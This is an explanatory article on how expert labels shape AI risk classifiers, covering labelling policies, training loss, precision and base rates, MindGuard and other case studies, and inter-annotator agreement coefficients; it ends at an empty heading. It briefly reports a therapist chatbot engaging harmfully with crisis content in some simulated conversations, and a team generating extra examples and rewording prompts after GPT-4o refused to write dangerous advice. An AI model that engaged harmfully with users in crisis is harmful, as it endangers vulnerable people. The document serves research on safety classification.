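# Expert labels for training AI risk classifiers: quality, disagreement and correction

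## What a risk classifier learns from labels

A risk classifier is a model that assigns a text to a risk category, such as safe or self-harm risk. The text may be a message to a chatbot, an advertisement, or a reply from an AI system. Most current risk classifiers are language models that developers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrower task, with labelled examples. A label is the category that an annotator, either a person or another model, has given to an example. When a risk falls within a profession's expertise, as suicide risk does for clinical psychologists, developers often ask members of that profession to label the examples. These expert labels carry more authority than others, but experts often disagree about the same text and are sometimes wrong. How their disagreements and errors affect the classifier depends on how training uses the labels.

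### Input, output and the consequence of a flag

A risk classifier sometimes takes a single message as input, but one for a chatbot usually needs the surrounding conversation too. In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for mental-health chatbots that reads the user's newest message and everything before it, then outputs one of three categories: safe, self-harm, or harm to others. The category indicates only whether the newest message should change how the system handles the conversation, and is not a diagnosis.

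User messages and AI replies need separate judgments because a safe question can get an unsafe answer. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that recommends stealing one from the zoo.

Systems respond to a classifier's flag in different ways. On Claude.ai, Anthropic runs a small model over active conversations, and a banner with helplines appears when the model detects possible suicidal thoughts. The model also flags fiction about suicide, which is tolerable when the consequence is a banner. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature with higher stakes, in which a flag can lead to a message to the user's friend or relative. A small team of trained reviewers reads every case before any notification goes out, and OpenAI aims to finish that review in under an hour.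 A classifier can also act as a first filter for a slower model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes small, fast classifiers that pick out content related to self-harm or biology for a larger reasoning model to examine.

Farinhas and colleagues tested the full system with simulated patients who brought up a crisis partway through a conversation. With one chatbot, GLM-4.6, the share of crises that got no safety response fell from 25.1% to 7.6% when a classifier could trigger an instruction to intervene. A language model judged the outcomes, and the researchers call the test illustrative.

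### From a policy to labelled examples

Labelling requires a written policy that defines the categories and the rules for applying them. The policy behind Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, has six risk categories. Under its self-harm category, if a person expresses an intent to harm themselves, any reply without links to health resources counts as unsafe, however supportive it is. Another company could reasonably choose a different rule, under which the same reply would be labelled safe.

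Inan and colleagues took opening messages from a public dataset and had a Llama model write replies. Meta's in-house red team, staff who specialise in provoking harmful behaviour from AI systems, then marked each message and each reply as safe or unsafe and named the category. Inan and colleagues used a random three quarters of the resulting 13,997 labelled prompts and responses for training. Only 89 of the prompts fell under suicide and self-harm, which leaves roughly 67 for training.

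Labeling rules usually need revision once annotators apply them to real messages. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI report that where instructions were imprecise, annotators relied on their own judgment and the labels became inconsistent. The team held regular calibration sessions on ambiguous cases and on cases where outside annotators and internal auditors disagreed, then rewrote the instructions with more examples of borderline content.

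An invented case makes the difficulty concrete. A support chatbot has a policy with two categories, "safe" and "at risk", and "at risk" means that the message indicates present danger of suicide or self-harm. Three messages arrive:

- "I'm drowning in work."
- "I was suicidal in my twenties, and therapy got me through it."
- "I've found a home for the dog, so nobody will have to worry after Friday."

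The first is a metaphor and the second reports a past danger, so both are safe under the policy. The message about the dog contains no alarming word, but it hints at a plan and belongs under "at risk". The MindGuard policy makes the same distinctions, but it could classify the second message differently, because a past attempt counts as self-harm risk if the user links it to current suicidal thoughts. Farinhas and colleagues argue that general-purpose classifiers misjudge such texts because their developers optimised them to detect sensitive topics. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something different after earlier signs of distress.

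### How training uses the label

For each message the classifier computes a probability for each category. In Llama Guard this is the probability that the first word of the model's output is "unsafe" and not "safe". Shieldstral, a classifier that Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* presented in August 2026, works in a similar way with "yes" and "no". The model produces a raw score for each of the two words, a for "yes" and b for "no", and a standard formula turns the scores into a probability:

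p(yes) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Training then compares the probability with the label. If p is the probability that the model gives to the labelled category, the loss for that example is −log p, with the natural logarithm. A model that gives the label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11; at 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Confident contradiction of the label is therefore very expensive. For two categories, with y = 1 for "at risk", y = 0 for "safe" and q for the probability of "at risk", the loss over all examples is the cross-entropy, which the lecture notes *Text Classification* (2026) derive from the principle of making the observed labels as probable as possible:

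L = −Σ [ y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q) ]

The table applies this to the three messages, with invented probabilities for a model that at first reacts mainly to alarming words.

| Message | Label | q before training | Loss | q after training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drowning in work | safe | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Suicidal in my twenties | safe | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| A home for the dog | at risk | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

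The average loss falls from 1.34 to 0.13. The training program calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each of the model's internal weights would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the step with further examples. For each example, the derivative of the loss with respect to the raw score for "at risk" is q − y. For the message about the dog, this is 0.15 − 1 = −0.85, which pushes the score strongly upwards. The push weakens as q approaches the label.

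This formula includes the label but not the policy or the true state of the person writing. If an annotator had marked the message about the dog as safe, its initial loss would have been 0.16 and training would have pushed q further down, making the classifier more likely to miss such messages. Label noise is the difference between the labels annotators give and the labels they would give if they applied the policy correctly.

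A traditional classifier does not receive the policy text as input. OpenAI describes it as inferring the policy from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common. Llama Guard does receive the policy, but its developers still had to use labels to teach it the connection between the policy and the correct answer. For some training examples, they deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the label to "safe", so the same text had different labels under different policies.

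### Precision, recall, threshold and base rate

The system flags a message when the probability the model gives it is above a set value, called the threshold. The trained model in the table flags the message about the dog at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

Suppose the invented chatbot receives 10,000 messages, 100 of them from people at risk. The classifier flags 140 messages, of which 90 come from people at risk and 50 are false alarms.

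| | At risk | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,850 | 9,860 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of risky messages that the classifier finds, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are risky, here 90 of 140, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.75. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 99.4%, but a classifier that never flags anything would score 99%. Google advises against using accuracy for imbalanced data for this reason, and Markov and colleagues stopped using it to check their annotators.

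Lowering the threshold usually finds more people and raises more false alarms. The same classifier might then find 96 of the 100 but raise 300 false alarms, for a recall of 96% and a precision of 24%. Whether that is an improvement is a judgment about how bad it is to miss a person compared with showing an unnecessary helpline banner or using an hour of a reviewer's time. Developers commonly choose the threshold on examples kept out of training. *PGuard* (2026), for example, takes its decision thresholds from a separate validation set.

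The base rate is the share of risky items in the population being classified. The invented example uses 1%, which is higher than some real rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or 500 in a million, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In a million messages, a classifier with the same recall and false-alarm rate as in the example (50 in 9,900, about 0.5%) would find 450 of those 500 and raise about 5,050 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 64% to 8% because risky messages are rarer, although the classifier has not changed. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

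Published error rates also need to be converted to precision. At 90% recall, the better MindGuard model wrongly flags 3.1% of safe messages, and Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters wrongly flags 6.6%. In the 10,000 messages, of which 100 are unsafe, these rates mean about 307 and 653 false alarms, and precision of 23% and 12%. On MindGuard's own test set, where 3.7% of messages are unsafe, the MindGuard model's precision would be about 53%. That test set contains only about 42 unsafe messages, so catching or missing one of them changes recall by more than two percentage points.

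Training sets often contain a far higher share of unsafe messages than live traffic, because a model learns little about danger from examples that are nearly all safe. In the MindGuard training data, about 38% of the messages are unsafe. A model trained on that mix gives scores that are too high for live traffic. If safe messages look the same in both settings, and risky messages do too, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of only about 1.6% when 1% of live messages are unsafe. Developers therefore have to set the threshold using data that resemble the traffic.

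### From OpenAI's moderation model to current classifiers

Markov and colleagues' 2022 system replaced the final layer of a GPT model with eight small output units, one for each category of undesired content. Changing the policy required new labels and retraining. Llama Guard, released in December 2023, kept the ordinary output of its base model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and took its categories from the prompt, so developers could change them without retraining.

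*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that that design now prevails and that current models have 1 to 9 billion parameters. The range in use is somewhat wider. *UniGuard* (2026) lists Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard among the widely used classifiers; the smallest Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion parameters, and Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion. *TRACE* (2026) reports that Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses. That is about 85 times as many as Meta collected for the first Llama Guard. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 or 120 billion parameters, reads a policy at run time and reasons about it before deciding. But OpenAI has observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better.

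### Four places where experts enter

Experts can contribute to the policy, the training labels, the reasons and the test set, but projects that advertise expert involvement often use experts for only some of these.

Psychologists helped write MindGuard's policy, which separates self-harm from harm to others because a clinician's duties differ. Self-harm calls for safety planning with the patient, while a credible threat to someone else can create a legal duty to protect that person. If the policy contains a mistake, annotators who follow it faithfully will reproduce the mistake in their labels, and it will affect every later stage.

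The language model GLM-4.6 labelled 5,812 messages from synthetic conversations to train MindGuard. It judged each message five times, and the majority verdict became the label. The conversations followed scenarios written with clinical advice. Meta's red team labelled the Llama Guard data by hand, but its expertise was in attacking AI systems rather than treating patients. OpenAI trained its internal reasoning model by rewarding it whenever its verdict matched the correct judgment of human experts.

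An expert can also supply a rationale, the written reason for a label. For the message about the dog, it might read "arranges care for a pet and sets a date, which suggests a plan". *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method. Its annotators wrote one sentence about what the user was trying to achieve and then judged the harm. The model learned to produce the sentence before the label, so the loss covered both. It clearly outperformed a model trained on the labels alone. The annotators don't have to be clinicians, but in a clinical domain the quality of the sentence depends on how well the writer understands the danger.

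The last place where expert judgment enters is the test set, where developers treat it as the correct answer, or reference label. Three licensed psychologists labelled the 1,134 user messages in the MindGuard test set, and the majority vote set each label. Errors in these labels change the classifier's measured recall and precision, but not the classifier itself. These errors therefore affect the developers' choice of threshold and their decision whether to release the model.

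## Who counts as an expert and how expert labels are collected

In labelling projects, "expert" can mean a person who knows the field, a person with practice in applying the labelling policy, or whoever has the authority to decide which label is correct. One person may fit all three descriptions, but in many projects they apply to different people.

### Field knowledge, policy training and authority

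Annotators who know the field can recognise danger that the text doesn't state. Farinhas and colleagues give the example "She pushes me, so I push her back", which contains no alarming keywords but in context can indicate abuse of an elderly person. The MindGuard policy treats such abuse as harm to others.

Expertise is often narrow. Thomson Reuters trained a language model with a focus on legal, tax and journalistic work. In *Thomson* (2026), a report on that model, Chen, Parker and colleagues warn that an experienced cardiologist may not be competent to judge a question about cancer. They recommend securing annotators from the right sub-specialty before fixing the scope of a study, because few people may qualify. Other projects define expertise more broadly. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a paper on false medical statements by AI systems, recruited general practitioners through Prolific,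 an online platform for hiring study participants, and relied on Prolific's screening to identify them.

Training in the policy is a separate qualification. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark of how models apply moderation rules to images and text, chose annotators who were familiar with interpreting policies, reviewing content or evaluating safety. Such people may well apply a self-harm rule more consistently than a psychologist who has read it once, but they are less able to tell whether the rule makes clinical sense.

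People other than the annotators can have authority over the final labels. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), two trained annotators labelled messages between patients and healthcare providers, and senior investigators led the meetings that settled their disagreements. The investigators' expertise was in communication coding and qualitative methods, which differs from medical expertise.

*Improving hate speech detection with large language models* (Umansky, Kubli and colleagues, 2026), a study of German-language hate speech, had different people in each of these roles. Three of the paper's co-authors were the authority, and the labels they agreed on counted as correct. The researchers also collected labels from several other groups, including 107 volunteer activists at a women's rights organisation. When the activists marked a comment as harmful, they were right more often than any other group, but they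 also missed harmful comments more often. The researchers suggest that the activists took part too rarely to calibrate their judgments over time. Three trained research assistants came closest to the co-authors' labels overall.

### From a draft policy to a final label

Chen and colleagues describe a workflow for collecting expert labels that they offer as a template for any field. They developed it to check model judges (language models that grade other models' output), but a risk classifier needs the same kind of reference labels. They base their recommendations on practical experience rather than an experiment comparing workflows. They put the most weight on the order of the steps. Experts label independently before they discuss anything, and after the main round they discuss only the disputed items.

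**Drafting and screening the policy.** The first draft usually has gaps that a project leader will not notice. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis of human evaluation guidelines from major language-processing conferences, in which 77% of the guidelines had at least one of eight types of weakness. The types are ethical oversights, unconscious bias, ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales, missing edge cases, unwarranted assumptions about what annotators know, inflexible instructions and a residual category. The invented chatbot policy, which defines "at risk" as present danger of suicide or self-harm, has an ambiguous definition. Two psychologists could interpret the message about the dog the same way and still disagree about whether a plan for Friday is a present danger.

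Chen and colleagues screen for these weaknesses in three steps. A language model drafts the policy from the task definition, the categories and the known edge cases. A person then revises the draft against the list of weaknesses, since some, such as bias, need human judgment. Finally, a language model checks the revised draft for any that remain. This costs much less than having clinicians find the same gaps.

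**Calibrating the annotators.** In a calibration round, the annotators all label the same small batch, compare their answers and revise the policy. Chen and colleagues choose varied and difficult cases for this batch, because a convenient sample of easy messages would produce agreement without testing the policy. In *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), which covers Chinese court decisions, the pilot round is meant to test the guideline and find labels with high disagreement, not to produce usable data. *RuleSafe-VL* excludes calibration items, which annotators have already discussed, from its published agreement statistics.

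Projects differ in how they run this round. The *STaR-DRO* team labelled its first 100 messages jointly, in batches of 20 over several meetings, whereas the *RuleSafe-VL* annotators labelled the pilot cases alone before comparing answers. Annotators who label together quickly learn a common interpretation, but a confident colleague can settle a question before anyone notices the disagreement, and the policy then stays ambiguous.

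**Labelling independently.** After calibration, each annotator labels the main set without seeing the others' answers. In *STaR-DRO*, two people each labelled the same 650 messages, in 13 batches of 50. *ChineseHarm-Bench* (2025), a test set of harmful Chinese content, instead used three professional annotators who mainly verified preliminary labels. They had experience in detecting harmful content and went through three calibration rounds. Verification is faster, but it gives annotators an answer to agree with, so a high rate of confirmation is weaker evidence than the same rate of agreement between people who labelled from scratch.

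**Setting the final label.** Projects turn individual labels into one reference label in several ways. Chen and colleagues send only disputed items back to the annotators and use the answer they agree on. If two annotators cannot agree, a neutral expert appointed in advance decides, so that the more persistent arguer does not win by default. Chen and colleagues advise against a simple majority vote. In *RuleSafe-VL*, if a label would require guessing about a user's history or intent, the annotator flags the case for adjudication instead of choosing a category.

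The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, used a numerical rule to resolve disagreements between graders. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), two professionals independently graded each piece of advice from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful). If their grades differed by more than one point, a third expert graded the item without seeing the earlier scores, and that grade became final. Otherwise the final grade was the rounded average. When two grades differ by exactly one point, the label depends on how halves are rounded. For example, grades of 1 and 2 average 1.5, which could become either 1 or 2.

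| Project | Who labels first | How the final label arises |
|---|---|---|
| MindGuard test set | Three psychologists | Majority vote |
| *STaR-DRO* | Two trained annotators | Consensus in meetings led by senior investigators |
| Hate-speech reference labels | Three expert co-authors | Discussion until all agree |
| Harmful-advice grader | Two professionals | Third expert for large gaps, otherwise rounded average |

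### MindGuard: what the psychologists supplied

MindGuard, a mental-health classifier from the company Sword Health, depended heavily on experts but was not trained on their labels. Farinhas and colleagues had ten licensed clinical psychologists play patients in text conversations with a chatbot that acted as a therapist. The psychologists worked from seven patient profiles they had helped design, including a 28-year-old marketing coordinator with moderate anxiety and a 58-year-old school principal who wakes at three every morning. For each profile they produced low-risk and high-risk conversations, with instructions to continue for 25 minutes and write at least ten messages.

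The 1,134 messages in the test set come from 67 of these conversations. The three psychologists who labelled the messages had not played patients, so no one rated messages they had written, knowing what they had meant. The psychologists saw everything up to the message in question, but the labelling tool hid the chatbot's reply until they had submitted a rating, because a reply containing a crisis helpline could have led them to think the message was dangerous.

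In the resulting test set, 1.8% of messages contain self-harm risk and 1.9% contain harm to others. The roughly 42 unsafe messages come from only 17 conversations, about a quarter of the total, so several may share one person's style of expressing danger.

The synthetic training conversations followed about 300 scenarios, with one language model playing the patient and another the therapist. A scenario could specify in detail how the danger would develop. In one, the patient talks about loneliness for five messages, wonders in the next two whether anyone would notice if they disappeared, and expresses a wish to die in the eighth. Unlike the psychologists, GLM-4.6 was given the whole conversation, including later messages, when it labelled the training data. Farinhas and colleagues chose this to get better labels, but it allowed GLM-4.6 to use hindsight that the finished classifier will not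 have.

MindGuard performed well by the psychologists' standard, although no psychologist labelled its training data. The larger model reached an AUROC of 0.982, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen unsafe message higher than a randomly chosen safe one. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 reached 0.970, and the largest gpt-oss-safeguard reached 0.960. MindGuard was fine-tuned from Qwen3Guard, whose 8-billion-parameter version wrongly flagged 15.0% of safe messages at 90% recall in its stricter setting. After fine-tuning, the figure was 3.1%. Part of that improvement comes from the change of policy, since Qwen3Guard has its own fixed categories.

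The test with simulated patients provides less independent support. It covered 145 attack scripts, each run five times. GLM-4.6, acting as the therapist, engaged harmfully with dangerous content in 13.7% of conversations on its own and in 3.3% when the smaller MindGuard model was added. But GLM-4.6 also wrote the classifier's training labels and judged the outcomes. If it misjudges some kind of crisis, the classifier may learn the same error and the judge may miss it. The psychologists' test set can reveal such an error if it includes that kind of crisis.

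### The argument for expert labels

Farinhas and colleagues explain why they used clinicians and not crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay. Clinicians learn to weigh intent, planning, vulnerability and protective circumstances together, and to notice how these change during a conversation. The researchers consider this difficult to reproduce with other annotators. Their reasoning supports a more general argument with three premises:

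1. Professional practice defines the risk.
2. Experts apply that definition better than other annotators do.
3. A classifier trained on expert labels inherits the better judgment.

The first premise is plausible when a category concerns what a professional would do, as MindGuard's categories do, but much weaker when the label is meant to predict what will happen to the person. *Doctors, suicide and mental illness* cites a systematic review which found that the overwhelming majority of people viewed as high risk will not kill themselves, while about half of all suicides occur among people viewed as low risk. The article also describes 21 deaths among doctors who were patients of a specialist health service, which had rated 16 of them as low risk and three as high risk.

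Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* that clinicians detect crises only slightly better than chance, citing research on predicting suicide attempts. An expert label on a message therefore records that a professional sees a reason to act. A classifier could reproduce such labels perfectly and still predict suicide poorly.

In a study by Nelson and colleagues, two clinicians reviewed 794 messages from a public safety dataset released by NVIDIA and changed 55 labels, or 6.9%. They moved 26 messages from safe to unsafe and 29 from unsafe to safe, so the total number of unsafe messages fell by only three. A check of the dataset's overall balance would have missed nearly all of the changes. The changes show that the clinicians and the earlier annotators applied different standards, but not that the clinicians were right, because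 the study treated their labels as correct and both clinicians were among its authors.

### Five groups label the same comments

The German hate-speech study tests the second and third premises together, because several groups labelled the same items under the same policy. Umansky and colleagues used 494 reader comments from two Swiss newspapers, including comments that moderators had hidden or deleted. Annotators first decided whether a comment was harmful, then labelled harmful comments as hate speech if they attacked a target and as toxic if they didn't. At least three people in each group labelled each comment, and the majority decision became the group's label.

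The three co-authors who set the reference labels first labelled the comments separately and agreed on close to 80% of them. They discussed the rest until they reached consensus. One of the three had long experience with marginalised groups. No profession defines hate speech the way clinical practice defines a crisis, and the researchers say that no absolute truth exists for such labels. A label counts as correct here if it agrees with the judgment of three informed people who applied a definition based on the United Nations' own.

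| Group | People | Labels compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistants | 3 | Closest overall |
| Prolific crowd workers | 53 | Second overall, weaker at separating hate speech from toxic speech |
| Activists | 107 | Highest precision and lowest recall for harmful speech |
| Citizen scientists | 24 | Good at finding harmful speech, poor at the finer distinction |
| Appen crowd workers | 17 | Much worse than the research assistants on both tasks |

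Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, matched or outperformed every group except the research assistants. Its F1 for harmful speech was 0.79, against 0.84 for the research assistants. It found 226 of 238 harmful comments (95% recall), but 106 of its 332 flags were wrong (68% precision), so fine-tuning mainly needed to reduce false flags.

Umansky and colleagues then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on each group's labels. They used the same 100 or 250 comments for every group, so differences between the groups' models come mainly from the labels. With 250 labels, the best models reached an F1 of 0.83 for harmful speech. For the three-way distinction, F1 rose from 0.65 to 0.71. Only the research assistants' labels reliably improved performance, mostly by reducing false alarms.

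The activists' labels made the model more precise but reduced its recall, and its F1 fell below the starting value. The labels had passed on the activists' caution along with their knowledge. By contrast, the citizen scientists' labels left the model almost unchanged, which the researchers attribute to the strength of what it had already learned. In this study, a consistent labelling habit therefore passed to the model more readily than scattered mistakes did.

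These results support the second premise more strongly for training in the policy than for knowledge of the field. The research assistants were not senior authorities on hate speech, but they produced better training labels than people with a strong commitment to the subject. Their training for the study may also have taught them to read the policy as its authors did, which would give them an advantage because the authors' labels were the standard. The four-point gain in F1 is modest for a corpus of this size.

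Umansky and colleagues conclude that labels help only when the annotators perform better than the model does without those labels. GPT-4o-mini is now an old and weak model. Annotators would probably have to perform better to help a stronger one, and labels that improved GPT-4o-mini might not improve it at all.

### The harmful-advice grader

Luettgau and colleagues needed a classifier to protect participants in an experiment where 2,302 people in the UK talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about a personal problem. The contractor Pareto recruited the experts. Its case study, *You Can't Prompt Your Way to Safety*, reports that experts graded 6,707 examples and that accuracy rose from 77% to 96% after fine-tuning. Pareto concludes that expert insight outperforms scale, since GPT-4o reached 93% without task-specific training.

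Before the grading began, nine expert advisers, including doctors, therapists and career coaches, designed the scales and drafted scenarios for every level of harm. They defined harm partly as deviation from best professional practice, so the project explicitly adopted the first premise. Language models then generated user messages and advice from these materials. Pareto found it hardest to generate examples for the most harmful levels, because models such as GPT-4o refused to write dangerous advice. The team generated extra examples to allow for refusals and explained the research purpose in its prompts.

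The institute's paper confirms the main figures: 6,707 examples before final filtering, and accuracies of 77% for Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning, 96% for the same model after fine-tuning and 93% for GPT-4o. But the test was much easier than Pareto's summary suggests. It was a two-way classification that counted levels 0 and 1 as safe and levels 3 and 4 as harmful, and left out level 2. On all five levels, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 70%, and most of its errors were close to the correct level.

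The team had also removed disputed items before dividing the data into training and test sets. It dropped 423 examples whose grades had a variance of 1 or more, such as an item graded 0, 3 and 3. (The paper reports 6,274 remaining examples, but the subtraction gives 6,284.) The team reasoned that a model would struggle to learn what experts could not agree on. Removing these items is defensible for training, but the test then measures performance only on cases where experts were fairly close. Ferrao and colleagues faced a similar problem with a four-point scale, where most disagreements were between neighbouring categories. They merged the categories into two, which avoids having a middle level to leave out.

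The filtering mattered because the graders often disagreed. Their agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.11 for mental health to 0.35 for medicine, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. When the team set the final grades, it ignored scores from graders with low agreement. Even with a shared rubric, the licensed professionals had not produced a single expert judgment, so the classifier learned from labels that the project had shaped by choosing graders and removing difficult items.

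The two-way test had 440 items. The fine-tuned model was 96% accurate and made about 18 errors, compared with about 31 for GPT-4o and about 101 for the original Llama model. The large improvement over the original model supports a limited form of the third premise, namely that a small model can learn to reproduce filtered expert grades. The fine-tuned model's lead over GPT-4o is about 13 items, and the paper calls it only a descriptive difference.

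The 19-point gain measures the benefit of fine-tuning on the experts' labels over no fine-tuning, so it does not show how much was gained by paying professionals for them. The institute did not train a second classifier on grades from crowd workers or from GPT-4o, which already agreed with the experts on 93% of the test items. Labels from either source might have produced nearly the same classifier.

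In the live experiment, the classifier checked each reply and triggered a new one if it detected harm. Reviewers read the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all replies potentially contained harmful advice. Without the filter, these would have reached 22 participants. Pareto writes that no harmful messages got through, but because reviewers read only flagged replies, they could not count harmful ones that the classifier had missed. Such misses were most likely at the middle level of harm, which the two-way training and test had left out.

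## Measuring agreement between annotators

An agreement coefficient measures how much annotators agree beyond chance. The figures of 0.11 to 0.35 for the harmful-advice graders are examples. Projects publish a coefficient to show that their labels depend more on the texts and the policy than on who did the labelling. Several coefficients are in use, and they can give very different values for the same labels when the risk is rare.

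### From raw agreement to coefficients

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how common each category is. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) describes two raters who each independently answer "positive" 90% of the time. They agree on 82% of items, because both say "positive" on 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "negative" on 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

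Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that such unconnected raters would reach:

κ = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₐ is raw agreement and pₑ is chance agreement. If the two annotators flag shares p₁ and p₂ of the items, then pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a textbook chapter by Kilem Gwet, gives an example with 100 cases. One rater puts 55 cases in the first category and the other puts 40. They agree on 35 cases in the first category and 40 in the second, so raw agreement is 0.75. Chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.49. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.51, which means the raters achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

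Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels that different annotators gave to the same item. Dₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the pool of all labels. With unordered categories, a pair of labels counts as 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. On an ordered scale, a gap of three levels can count for more than a gap of one. Alpha also works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, so it suits projects where each expert labels only part of the data. With two annotators and complete data, it nearly equals Scott's pi, an older coefficient that uses the average of the two annotators' shares. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing coefficients, equates alpha with Cohen's kappa in that situation, but the two are close only if the two annotators use each category at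 similar rates.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa with a different estimate of chance. For two categories, with s as the average share of items that the annotators flag:

AC1 = (pₐ − g) / (1 − g), where g = 2s(1 − s)

Gwet assumes that annotators are certain about some items and label the rest at random, with each category equally likely. He takes a nearly even split of labels as a sign of more random labeling. The choice of coefficient hardly matters when the categories are about equally common. In the example with 100 cases, alpha and AC1 are both 0.50 and kappa is 0.51.

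The intraclass correlation is used for numerical scores and estimates how much of their variation comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters and random error. It has several variants, so a project needs to name the one it used. If one psychologist always scores exactly one point higher than another, the variant for consistency, ICC(3,1), is perfect, while the variant for absolute agreement, ICC(2,1), is lower. Other variants describe the average of several raters' scores, which is normally more reliable than one rater's score. The result also depends on how much the items differ. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) found an alpha of 0.81 but an intraclass correlation of 0.28 where AI judges gave nearly everything a top score.

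| Coefficient | Suitable labels | Annotators | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Categories | Two at a time | High whenever one category dominates |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories; ordered levels in a weighted version | Two | Unstable when a category is rare |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ordered levels or numbers | Two or more | Depends on the chosen distance between labels |
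| Gwet's AC1 | Unordered categories; a version called AC2 handles ordered levels | Two or more | Can be high for unrelated labels |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Two or more | Depends on the variant and the spread of scores |

MindGuard's three categories have no order, so alpha, AC1 or pairwise kappa would fit. A harm grade from 0 to 4 needs a coefficient that treats a disagreement between 0 and 4 as worse than one between 3 and 4.

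### When the risky category is rare

Suppose two annotators label the same 1,000 messages. Each flags 40, and 20 of those are messages they both flag. In a second set of 1,000 messages, each flags 500, and 480 of those are messages they both flag. In both sets, the annotators disagree about 40 messages.

| | 40 flags each | 500 flags each |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 20 | 480 |
| Only one flags | 40 | 40 |
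| Neither flags | 940 | 480 |
| Raw agreement | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Chance agreement in kappa | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

In the first set, chance agreement is 0.04² + 0.96² = 0.9232. Agreement could therefore exceed chance by at most 0.0768, and the annotators exceeded it by 0.0368, or 48% of the maximum, which gives a kappa of 0.48. *ragR* (2026), a paper on software for evaluating AI answers, points out that the few items in the rarer category determine kappa almost entirely in such cases. The low kappa reflects real disagreement, because when one annotator flags a message, the other also flags it only half the time.

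Kappa can also be misleading or undefined when an annotator never flags anything. If only one annotator flags nothing, raw agreement equals chance agreement and kappa is exactly 0, even if the other flags just one message in 1,000 and they agree on the remaining 999. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, reports such zeros alongside high raw agreement. If neither annotator flags anything, the formula gives 0/0, so kappa is undefined.

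Farinhas and colleagues report that all three psychologists gave the same label to 94.4% of the 1,134 messages in the MindGuard test set, with an alpha of 0.57. They call the agreement high and attribute the much lower alpha to the imbalance between categories. When only two of the three psychologists agree, one of the three possible pairs still matches, so pairwise agreement is about 96.2%. The published alpha implies that chance alone would produce about 91.2%. The psychologists' agreement therefore exceeded chance by about 5 percentage points, out of a possible 8.8.

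Imbalance is only part of the explanation, because the psychologists disagreed about more messages (about 64) than they labelled unsafe by majority (about 42). If every dispute was between "safe" and one of the risk categories, the published figures imply that roughly 24 of the 42 unsafe labels were unanimous and 18 had one dissenter. In about 46 other messages, one psychologist saw a risk but the other two chose "safe", so a classifier that flags one of these messages is counted as raising a false alarm. The better MindGuard model's false-alarm rate of 3.1% amounts to about 34 messages, and one psychologist may also have seen a risk in some of them.

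The base rate also makes kappas from different datasets hard to compare. If two annotators each find 90% of risky messages and wrongly flag 1% of safe ones, with independent errors, their kappa is 0.80 when half of the messages are risky and 0.42 when 1% are. A team that first labels a test set with many risky messages and then a sample of live traffic could therefore see its kappa fall by half even if the annotators' skill doesn't change.

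### The dispute over kappa and AC1

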